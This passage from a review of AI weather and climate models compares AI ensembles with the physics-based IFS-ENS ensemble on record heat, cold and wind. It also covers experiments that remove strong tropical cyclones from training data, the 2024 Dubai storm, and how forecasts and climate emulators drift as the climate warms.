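A value barely above a record is a weak test of extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues set thresholds k standard deviations beyond the record, above it for heat and wind and below it for cold. They used the ERA5 record for each grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2021, and the standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes. For example, if a place has a July record of 38 °C and its yearly July maximum has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the threshold at k = 2 is 41 °C.

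All four AI ensembles tested over land in 2022 beat IFS-ENS on heat, with ERA5 as the truth. The four were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced, coarser-grid version of GenCast. Their relative advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted skill was 18 to 34 per cent at the record and 55 to 62 per cent at k = 2. Ten days ahead, it was 2 to 10 per cent at the record and 26 to 46 per cent at k = 2.

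Two-day skill for cold started higher, at 34 to 41 per cent, and mostly held steady. It fell to 20 per cent at k = 2 for ArchesWeatherGen but rose to 42 per cent for WeatherNext 2. On this score, the only forecast worse than IFS-ENS was U-Cast's at the deepest threshold ten days ahead, and the gap was small.

The AI ensembles did less well on wind. At the record, two days ahead, three of them beat IFS-ENS by 16 to 19 per cent, but GenCast-mini was 29 per cent worse. At k = 2 and ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were also about 5 per cent worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout. Over all wind cases two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were nearly 20 per cent worse than IFS-ENS, although they were better on records. Single-forecast models tend to show the reverse pattern.

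### Where the advantage on heat comes from

The growing advantage on heat is less impressive than it looks, because a model can improve its score a great deal by giving lower probabilities than IFS-ENS when the heat threshold is not exceeded. Nearly all of the almost five million cases behind each score are of this kind, where a case is one grid cell at one time. The sample contains 5,129 cases of heat above the record itself but only 28 at k = 2, and several of those 28 may belong to the same heatwave.

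Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record level, two days ahead, came from cases where no record fell. For the other three models, the share was 54 to 58 per cent. When records did fall, the full CRPS of WeatherNext 2 was 3 per cent worse than that of IFS-ENS, and in the 28 deepest cases it was 18 per cent worse.

Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, so neither half of the split is enough to show which forecast is better. But the worry about a cap was whether a network can predict heat far beyond the old record, and a gain on quiet days is little evidence of that.

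Deep cold provides better evidence on that point. At k = 2, two days ahead, all four AI ensembles did better than IFS-ENS in the cases where the cold came. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score in those cases was 0.38 °C, about half that of IFS-ENS (0.74 °C), though its score on other days was slightly worse. A network with a firm limit on how cold its forecasts can get should not score this well. The sample is again small, at 203 cases.

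The choice of reference also affects these results. When scored against HRES-fc0, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than IFS-ENS for heat at the record threshold and became better only further beyond it. The thresholds still came from ERA5, so this check does not remove every mismatch. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that part of the models' growing advantage may arise because IFS-ENS has a slightly different climate from ERA5.

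### Does the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records or too many?

Wessel and colleagues found that IFS-ENS forecasts too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecasts more than eight times too many deep ones. The "occurrence ratios" they report are easy to confuse because Wessel and colleagues divide observed events by forecast events, while Van Velthoven and colleagues do the reverse. A ratio above 1 therefore means too few forecast records in the first study (1.48) and too many in the second (8.31).

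*Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026) helps to connect the other two studies. It tested forecasts of each day's maximum temperature over land in 2022 against ERA5. For all three studies, the table shows forecast events divided by observed events, so values above 1 mean that more events were forecast than observed.

| Study | Threshold and lead time | Reference | IFS-ENS | WeatherNext 2 |
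|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wessel and colleagues | Record for the month and hour, 3 days | HRES-fc0 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | Record daily maximum for the month, 1–7 days | ERA5 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Two standard deviations beyond the monthly record, 2 days | ERA5 | 8.31 | 0.68 |

Time of day probably explains much of the gap between the first two values for IFS-ENS. Wessel and colleagues' three-day forecasts are for midnight Universal Time, when it is night over most land. They found IFS-ENS much better calibrated by day, when most record daily maxima occur.

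The jump to 8.31 has more to do with how far out in the tail the threshold lies, because the same small bias produces a much larger ratio there. If temperatures follow a bell curve and a forecast runs too warm by half a standard deviation, it will exceed a threshold two standard deviations above normal 2.9 times as often as it should, and one four standard deviations above normal 7.3 times as often. The surplus is still tiny in absolute terms, equivalent to roughly 230 forecast cases instead of 28, out of nearly five million. Using ERA5 as the truth does not fully explain the surplus, since HRES-fc0 had just 21 such cases on the same land. IFS-ENS can therefore have too narrow a spread in most places, and miss ordinary records there, while running too hot in a few others.

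The values for WeatherNext 2 depend mainly on the reference. Its developers tuned it on HRES-fc0, and it forecasts about the right number of records by that standard. On the coarse grid of Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES-fc0 has about 30 per cent fewer heat records over land than ERA5, so a model that reproduces HRES-fc0 will forecast too few against ERA5. (On the finer grid of Wessel and colleagues, with records defined by the hour, HRES-fc0 has 28 per cent more. No fixed adjustment would convert one study's results into the other's.)

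Wang and colleagues also show that the total number of records forecast is a poor measure of skill by itself. Measured against ERA5, IFS-ENS forecast nearly the right number of records, while WeatherNext 2 forecast barely a third of that number. WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score (0.0025 versus 0.0028, where lower is better) because IFS-ENS put much of its probability on the wrong days and places.

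Correcting the forecasts can make them worse at predicting records. Wang and colleagues applied a version of EMOS that relearned its settings from the previous 60 days of forecasts. It greatly improved WeatherNext 2's overall accuracy, cutting its CRPS from 0.96 to 0.69 °C, but the model went from forecasting 0.37 times the observed number of records to forecasting 1.97 times. The ratio for IFS-ENS rose from 1.09 to 2.81, and its Brier score for records got worse. The correction optimises accuracy across the whole temperature range, so records have little effect on it. A second adjustment, fitted only to the probability of a record, brought WeatherNext 2's ratio to 0.97 and improved its Brier score. However, that adjustment works for one fixed threshold and does not correct the rest of the tail.

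### What single forecasts know about records

The success of AI ensembles raises the question of whether single-forecast AI models lack information about records or only express it badly. GraphCast's good results on records after its forecasts are converted to probabilities suggest that the information is there. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) had introduced this conversion method for weather in general. Biegert and colleagues also compared GraphCast's converted scores with those of GenCast, its ensemble counterpart. The two correlated strongly across grid points and lead times, for records as well as for milder extremes. Much of the ensemble's information about records therefore seems to be present in the single forecast.

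*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between missed records and false alarms. (Zhang also led the global study that found physics-based models better on records.) In 2022 HRES missed 47 per cent of heat records, and 65 per cent of the records it forecast did not occur. Aurora missed 73 per cent, but 29 per cent of its forecast records were false alarms. HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora forecast 0.4 times as many.

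Which pattern is better depends on how much harm each error does. One common score for extremes, the threshold-weighted squared error, penalizes a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. If the forecast is one degree above the record and the outcome is one degree below, the penalty is 3; if the forecast is one degree below and the outcome one degree above, it is 1. On this score, HRES did worst at longer lead times. City officials who worry more about missing a heatwave than about issuing an unnecessary warning would want a score that penalizes misses more.

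Converting a single forecast to probabilities is not enough to produce a working forecast of records, because the conversion uses only outcomes that have already occurred. If a forecaster fits it to past data that include the old record, the probability of breaking that record is exactly zero, and every model gets the same score. The statistical method therefore has the hard cap that critics suspected in the neural networks, while an ensemble that generates new values does not.

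### A local record may be familiar elsewhere

Even the most extreme thresholds in these tests are local, so the models may have learned from similar weather elsewhere, as with the Dubai storm. For example, the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains many afternoons that hot in southern Spain.

Some of the records may not have been new to the model. Wessel and colleagues defined them relative to 1979–2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. A value that beat the 1979–2017 record might therefore be lower than one the model had seen at the same place in 2019. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using a later baseline. Their weakest model, GenCast-mini, had trained only on data up to 2018, and it also beat IFS-ENS on heat and cold records when scored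 against ERA5.

Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that AI ensembles may still have trouble beyond the training distribution. Their results show only that any such trouble does not yet make these ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat. Neither study separates records that were new only for their location from conditions with no close match in the training data.

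## Can a weather model forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on?

A weather model probably can't forecast a storm stronger than any of its kind in its training data. In the main experiment on this question, an AI weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) forecast that the strongest ones would stop strengthening or weaken. It did much better when its training data included strong cyclones from another ocean. A storm that far exceeds the local record can therefore still be predictable, as was the storm that flooded Dubai in 2024.

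### Taking the strong storms out

Ordinary tests cannot show which past storms a network's forecast depends on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, addressed this by controlling the training data. "Gray swans" are extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the record. They trained FourCastNet, which predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps, on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

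| Training data | What is missing | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Whether FourCastNet can forecast the strongest cyclones at all |
| No strong cyclones | Every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | Whether weaker cyclones are enough to learn from |
| Random cut | The same number of snapshots, none of them with strong cyclones | Whether having less data explains a failure |
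| No strong Pacific cyclones | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific | Whether strong cyclones in other oceans can fill the gap |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | The same, for the Atlantic |

The global cut removed a quarter of the data, including virtually all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. Each deleted snapshot also contained ordinary weather from the rest of the world, so the researchers used the random cut to check whether losing that weather affected the results. For each version, they trained five networks from different random starting weights, so that the result would not depend on one unlucky training run. All 25 networks had to be trained from scratch, because a pretrained one would already have learned from the storms. Each took about a week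 on four graphics processors, which is why the team chose FourCastNet over a newer model that needs more computing power, such as GraphCast.

The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call them Category 5 storms by the standards of ERA5, although more than 20 real cyclones reached Category 5 in those years. The researchers started forecasts one day before each storm's pressure passed 988 hPa and again one day after. Running five networks from 51 slightly different starting states per storm gave 5,100 forecasts for each starting time.

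### Storms that stall at the edge of the data

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in September 2023. The networks trained on the full data, or with some data removed at random, forecast this strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken from the start and then slowly recover, with its pressure never falling below 980 hPa in five days.

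The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that began before a storm passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day. The predicted storm then almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980 hPa. In forecasts that began after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the predicted storm weakened at once, towards pressures found in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was unstable and about to break down.

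The networks trained on randomly cut data did about as well as the fully trained ones, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. The forecaster's dilemma does not explain it either, because although the researchers chose the storms by outcome, they tested all the networks on the same storms. Even the fully trained networks forecast these storms as somewhat too weak, but only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

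The usual test scores would not have revealed the problem. The three versions had similar skill for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' paths about as well as the fully trained ones. The failed forecasts also looked plausible. For Lee, they showed a Category 3 hurricane, with no sign in the output that a much stronger one was coming.

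But the way the researchers cut the data may exaggerate the failure. They also had to delete the two snapshots before each strong one, so no training example shows a storm crossing the limit. Suppose storms at 992 hPa are equally likely to be at 996, 992, 986 or 982 hPa six hours later. On average they strengthen, to 989 hPa. Deleting every case that ends below 988 hPa raises the average to 994 hPa, so the remaining storms weaken on average. A network trained on these cases would learn, correctly for that data, that storms stop strengthening near the limit. In real records, examples become rarer gradually towards the strongest storms, so this effect should be weaker.

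The experiment also covers just one model and one type of storm. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn similarly, but they describe this as speculation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a different kind of network that continues a storm from six hours of observed rainfall. After a similar cut removed the most severe storms from its training data, StormGen generated storms well into the excluded range. But its users specify how intense the storm should be, which a forecasting model has to predict.

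### Why deep lows outside the tropics did not help

The mid-latitude storms that remained in the training data also had pressures below 988 hPa, but they differ from tropical cyclones in their energy source and wind pattern. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its winds are fastest near the centre. A mid-latitude storm draws on the contrast between warm and cold air.

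In the tropics, winds increase markedly as the pressure drops below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes, the link between pressure and wind is much looser, and very low pressure often occurs with light winds.

Training on strong cyclones from another tropical ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones forecast strengthening for all 13 test storms in the western Pacific, from every starting time used. For three of those storms, they did about as well as the fully trained networks. The networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also forecast strengthening for every Atlantic test storm, and both versions forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms.

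The recovery was only partial, perhaps because these networks had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounted for about 51 per cent of the snapshots removed in the global cut, and the North Atlantic for only 9 per cent. Sun and colleagues were surprised that the networks recovered at all, because the inputs implicitly indicate location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

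### A physical balance that the forecasts break

Physical laws link the wind in a cyclone to its pressure, and a model that had learned this link might be able to apply it to stronger storms. Above the layer of air slowed by friction with the surface, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around the storm, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f the strength of the effect of the Earth's rotation at the storm's latitude. Meteorologists call this relation gradient-wind balance. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 25 metres per second requires the pressure surface to rise by 1.4 metres per kilometre outwards. A wind of 50 metres per second requires a rise of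 5.4 metres per kilometre, almost four times as much, so a straight-line rule fitted to weak storms would be inaccurate for strong ones.

Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's cyclones don't satisfy the balance between pressure and wind, unlike those in ERA5. The forecast pressure field implies that the strongest winds should be further out than the model puts them. Networks trained on the full dataset violate the balance about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, yet they forecast the storms fairly well. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failure on unseen storms, and forcing a network to satisfy the balance might not fix it.

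### What the Dubai storm adds

The Dubai storm's rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the local maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast predicted a 12-hour peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead and more than 40 mm eight days ahead. AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, did about as well. FuXi predicted the time and place correctly but only about 25 mm of rain five days ahead.

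GraphCast might have managed this by extrapolation, learning from weaker storms around Dubai and extending the pattern. Or it might have relied on translocation, learning from storms of the same type elsewhere that were at least as strong. Translocation would not work for a storm that is unprecedented worldwide, because it needs a comparably strong example from somewhere.

Much of the evidence for translocation at Dubai is indirect. Retraining GraphCast without the other strong storms would have been a conclusive test, but it was too expensive. The training data contained suitable storms elsewhere, and the researchers showed that GraphCast and AIFS use information from distant places. When they calculated how slight changes in the weather elsewhere would affect the six-hour rain forecast for Dubai, both models were sensitive to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific.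 The researchers acknowledge that using distant inputs in a forecast does not prove that a model learned from distant storms. Translocation could also occur because GraphCast uses the same weights in different regions, so a rule learned from storms in Florida can also apply in Dubai.

A revised version of the study includes a more direct test. The researchers trained GraphCast further on data from 2008 to 2017, after capping rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours. The retrained model predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai. It still predicted the storm's circulation correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

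This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another. It is weaker evidence that the model needed strong examples, because the researchers altered the storms instead of removing them. In the altered data, even an exceptional flow of moist air produces no more than 30 mm of rain, and a model that could extrapolate would learn this false rule too. The cyclone experiment is better evidence on whether strong examples are necessary.

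The Dubai storm was also unusually easy to predict, because large-scale weather patterns drove it. Magnusson and colleagues report that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble first showed signs of extreme rain ten days ahead, and that AIFS showed them one or two days later. The exact amount of rain was much harder to predict. Even on the final day, forecasts from members of the physics-based ensemble ranged from 20 to almost 200 mm for the grid cell containing Dubai.

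### Too few examples or too much smoothing?

GraphCast underpredicts the heaviest rain even when its training data include heavier rain. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest Dubai-type storms in the northern hemisphere between 2020 and 2023. These storms peaked at about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm. The researchers chose these storms because they turned out to be the wettest, which can exaggerate underprediction, but GraphCast also produced too few extreme values across all its forecasts for April 2024.

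One possible cause is data imbalance, meaning that rare cases have little effect on the average training error. Giving strong storms more weight in training could help, but only if the training data contain some. For storms stronger than any on record worldwide, Sun and colleagues suggest adding simulated examples from physics-based models.

Spectral bias is a separate problem that can occur even when the training data contain plenty of strong storms. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, so their forecast maps are too smooth and underestimate narrow peaks in rainfall. Remedies include diffusion models such as GenCast and training that penalises missing detail.

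Squared error encourages smoothing too. Suppose 50 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and none in the next. A forecast that puts all 50 mm in the wrong cell has a total squared error of 5,000 because it is wrong in both cells, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of no rain has an error of 2,500, and one that puts 25 mm in each cell has an error of 1,250. The blurred forecast has the lowest error of the three, although it halves the peak.

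FuXi predicted about 25 mm of rain for the Dubai storm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so rarity cannot explain the difference. Smoothing may explain it, because FuXi's rainfall maps also lost detail as the lead time grew, and by day ten even their large-scale patterns had faded. GraphCast's maps got only slightly worse. One likely reason is that FuXi's training counted errors up to 13 days ahead, compared with three for GraphCast, and smooth forecasts score better at long range.

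Sun and colleagues attribute all of this to spectral bias, the difficulty networks have in learning fine detail. But a loss of detail that grows with lead time looks more like averaging over possible futures, which would flatten peaks even if the network could learn fine detail easily. Sun and colleagues accept that smoothing could have hidden some ability of the model to extrapolate.

AI models showed a similar contrast between large-scale patterns and fine detail in the High Plains cold front of December 2022. They correctly forecast its timing but missed its sharpness. The National Weather Service (2022) reported that temperatures around Cheyenne, Wyoming, fell by more than 40 °F (22 °C) in less than an hour. Messori and colleagues cite a measured drop of 13.8 °C in ten seconds.

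A model with grid points 28 km apart cannot represent a change that abrupt, whatever its training data contain. A physics-based simulation with a 600-metre grid produced a front with a more realistic structure, but the front still moved too slowly. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, the same reliance on past patterns may have kept the models from reproducing what was unusual about this front.

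### Better tracks, but winds still too weak

Newer AI models are very good at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each forecast, they turned the storm positions in the ensemble members into a probability map, then scored the probability density at the storm's actual position.

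FGN beat IFS-ENS on this score for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent. A storm was included only if it appeared in at least ten members of every ensemble at five or more lead times. The score excludes members that failed to produce the storm, but that does not seem to favour the AI models. Across the 53 storms, an average of 79 per cent of FGN's members produced the storm, compared with 66 per cent of IFS-ENS's.

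FGN and GenCast still made the peak winds too weak at short and medium lead times, while the average bias of IFS-ENS stayed within 10 per cent. Part of the problem may come from ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Developers trained both AI models on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0, where cyclones are stronger, but the storms the models forecast still resemble those in ERA5 more closely.

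The models reproduced the link between wind and pressure better. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the forecast storms by peak wind and by lowest pressure. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0. This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance because it checks only whether stronger winds go with lower pressure, not whether the wind speed is right for a given pressure.

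Chalumeau and colleagues did not repeat the removal experiment. Their models had trained on decades of data that included strong cyclones, and many of their test storms were no stronger than those in the training data. Accurate track forecasts are especially weak evidence about whether a model can extrapolate, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. FourCastNet predicted paths well even without any strong cyclones in its training data.

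## What happens when the climate moves away from the training years?

AI weather forecasts stay skilful in a warmer climate, though their temperatures tend to drift towards those of the training years. Climate emulators, networks that simulate the atmosphere or ocean for years at a time, have more serious problems. Several reproduce too little of the recent warming, and when researchers raised ocean temperatures in eight AI models, the land cooled in three of them.

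Warming shifts the whole temperature distribution almost everywhere at once, whereas a record-breaking day is unusual in one region while the rest of the globe looks much as it did in the training years. Suppose July days at some place averaged 20 °C in the training years, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the average then rises to 21.5 °C. An average July day is now warmer than 69 per cent of the July days in the training data. It may not break a local record, but it comes with warmer seas, moister air and less ice than a similar day did in the training data.

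A weather forecast starts from recent observations that already reflect much of the warming, and its errors have only a week or two to grow. A climate emulator also advances in short steps, but nobody restarts it from new observations. Its users typically supply sea surface temperatures, sea ice and sometimes carbon dioxide, and it produces the rest. Its simulated weather soon stops matching the real weather on any given day, so researchers judge it by averages, trends and the frequency of extremes. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), developers still train most of these emulators on forecasts of a few days.

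### Forecasts for a simulated 2049

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast weather in other climates without retraining. Each model made ten-day forecasts starting on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting fields for 1955 came from ERA5 and were about 1.4 °C colder than those for 2023. The fields for 2049 came from a detailed physics-based simulation and were about 1.5 °C warmer than those for 2023.

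Temperature errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023, which suggests that large-scale weather systems develop much the same way in a warmer world. But the forecasts drifted. In the cold conditions of 1955, forecasts from AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 °C over ten days. In 2049, AIFS's forecasts cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather's by 0.07 °C. GraphCast's global average hardly changed, but only because warming over the tropical oceans offset cooling over land. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also cooled by 0.03 °C a day in both 1955 and 2023, so the changing climate doesn't account for all of their cooling in 2049.

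All three models forecast strong cooling over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where much of the simulated sea ice had disappeared by 2049. None of them takes sea ice as an input, and ice usually covered that part of the ocean in the training years. This is a small example of a novel regime, because the relation between place, season and temperature had changed.

The test may overstate the skill of AIFS and GraphCast, because both were fine-tuned on data from the version of the ECMWF model used to simulate 2049. The cold drift is less likely to be an artefact, because when Rackow and colleagues took both the starting fields and the reference from the simulation, for 2020, 2025 and 2049, they found a strong cold bias only in 2049.

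### Recent winters that come out too cold

The same drift appears in forecasts of weather that has already happened. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined northern winter temperatures over land, excluding Greenland and Antarctica. They checked forecasts from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet version 2 for the five winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25. They also ran ACE2, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, five times from 1940 and checked the years 1996 to 2010, which its developers had left out of training.

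FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and ACE2 were all too cold compared with ERA5. FourCastNet's average bias was −0.35 °C two days ahead and −0.45 °C nine days ahead. For Pangu-Weather it was −0.26 °C and −0.07 °C, and for ACE2 −0.35 °C. The predicted temperatures mostly resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and in the eastern United States ACE2 lagged by about 30 years. The FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecasts started from American analyses instead of ERA5, so a mismatch between the two datasets could explain part of their bias, but not ACE2's.

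The weather models' hottest predictions were the most biased. In nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet's hottest tenth of temperatures was 0.91 °C too cold, while its coldest tenth was about right. Pangu-Weather's hottest tenth was 0.34 °C too cold and its coldest tenth 0.12 °C too warm. Landsberg and Barnes attribute this to a shortage of hot examples. The training data contained two to three times as many values at or below the coldest tenth of recent temperatures as at or above the hottest tenth.

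Smoothing could produce much the same pattern. If every FourCastNet forecast were 0.45 °C too cold, and smoothing also moved both tails 0.45 °C towards the middle, the hottest tenth would be 0.9 °C too cold and the coldest tenth would be correct, which almost exactly matches the published figures. Smoothing doesn't explain the average cold bias, but it could explain the difference between the tails, so that difference is weak evidence that the models lacked hot examples.

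ACE2 did worst on the coldest temperatures. Its training data go back to 1940, and over much of the Northern Hemisphere the coldest winter days have warmed faster since then than the mildest ones. The older data are therefore most out of date for the coldest days. ACE2's bias was largest in North America, Europe and Russia, where winters have warmed quickly, and it was smaller in summer. The weather models' training data begin in 1979 and show no such difference in warming between cold and warm days.

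ACE2's cold bias looks like a pull towards the average training year, which was about 1975. It can't come from an inability to go beyond the warmest training years, because ACE2 had also trained on most years from 2011 to 2022, which were warmer than the test period, and it receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input.

### Error as a function of the shift

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, measured how fast errors grow as conditions move away from the training data. Their main measure of the shift is the energy distance. For two sets of conditions X and Y it is

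ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where E is an average, ‖·‖ is the distance between two cases, and X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same sets. The formula compares distances between the sets with distances inside them. If one set contains the temperatures 0 and 2 °C and the other 3 and 5 °C, the average distance is 3 between the sets and 1 within each, so the energy distance is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. For identical sets it is zero.

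This and two other measures, applied to ERA5, showed that the atmosphere has moved steadily further from its 1979–1988 state. But forty years of warming provide only one such shift, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used the change between seasons as a substitute. They first trained up to 200 small networks per region to estimate monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, networks that handled the shift from the cool season to the warm one better also tended to handle the shift from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025 better.

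They then tested seven network designs, including five leading entries from a public competition. These networks are parametrisations, which calculate the effects of clouds and other processes too small for a climate model's grid, unlike ACE2, which emulates the whole climate. They trained each network on one season in one region and tested it on the other three seasons, which gave 336 networks and 1,008 tests.

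Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the researchers divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season. If a winter-trained network has an error of 1.5 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 1.0, the ratio is 1.5. On average, this ratio rose with the energy distance across regions, seasons, types of output and network designs. There were exceptions, and for some outputs a network trained on a different season did better than one trained on the test season.

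The tests by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues are good evidence that error grows with distance from the training data, but they don't support the paper's broader conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond that data. The tests included no whole-atmosphere emulators, and each network had trained on only one season. Emulators in practical use train on all four seasons, which already cover summer heat and winter cold. The slope of the trend can't be used to estimate how much error a given amount of global warming would add.

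### Extremes copied, soil moisture missing

An emulator's errors can also come from its "parent", the data it was trained on. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang (2026) ran three versions of ACE2 with historical sea temperatures. Two had been trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, and one on ERA5.

SHiELD exaggerates summer heat over land. Its 99th-percentile summer departure from normal is 13 per cent larger than ERA5's, while its coldest winter departures are 18 per cent too small. The two emulators trained on SHiELD had nearly the same errors, at 9 to 10 per cent for summer heat and 17 to 21 per cent for winter cold, whereas the one trained on ERA5 stayed within 4 per cent of ERA5. In 2001–2010, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold used, which ranged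 from 25 °C to 35 °C. ACE2 reproduced this excess when trained on SHiELD and roughly matched ERA5's count when trained on ERA5.

The match with ERA5 is consistent with ACE2's cold bias in winter, because hot days mostly fall in summer. It is also little evidence of how ACE2 would perform in a warmer future, because both versions in that comparison had trained on years before and after 2001–2010.

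The emulators failed to reproduce the persistence of conditions on land. In summer, the correlation between a day's temperature anomaly and later ones fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the emulators, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. Wet soil keeps evaporating water and cooling the air for weeks after rain, but ACE2 has no variable for soil moisture. The summer correlation between evaporation and rainfall two to four weeks earlier was only 17 to 23 per cent as strong in the emulators as in their parents. The emulators therefore cannot represent a drought that dries the soil and makes a later heatwave worse, and Gan Zhang warns that this may lead them to underestimate extremes as the climate warms.

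### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

Past climates can also test a model without pushing its inputs outside their training range. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate. The emulator predicts temperature and salinity from month to month at different depths, given the heat, wind and sunlight at the surface. They then supplied surface conditions from a simulation of 6,000 years ago, when a different orbit gave the Earth different seasons.

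The emulator captured the pattern of the new seasons well. Its predicted change in seasonal temperature range in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in the physics-based simulation, but was only about two-thirds as large. Two simpler models that used only surface conditions, and not the ocean's previous state, reached correlations of 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves.

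The emulator did not reproduce the slow cooling of the deeper ocean. After 150 simulated years, its map of temperature changes between 200 and 1,000 metres had a correlation of 0.01 with the correct map. Yet in every region, at most 0.01 per cent of temperature and salinity values lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a standard simulation of doubled carbon dioxide. So an emulator can respond wrongly to a changed climate even when almost every individual value is within the training range. When Subel and Zanna compared versions saved at different stages of training, a lower error on ordinary test data didn't guarantee a better response.

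### Warming the sea under NeuralGCM

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a model developed at Google that combines a physical core with a neural network. The core solves equations for the large-scale motion and heat of the air. The network adds the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and other small-scale processes, working on one vertical column of air at a time. The developers trained the network while it was connected to the core, using forecasts of up to five days, so that it learned to work with the core's calculations.

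When Kochkov and colleagues ran NeuralGCM with historical sea temperatures, 22 of 37 forty-year runs stayed stable to the end, and all 22 followed the observed global warming. They then warmed the sea surface uniformly. With 1 or 2 °C of added warmth, the model reproduced some of the well-established effects of warming. At 4 °C, its response departed from expectations and the simulated climate drifted.

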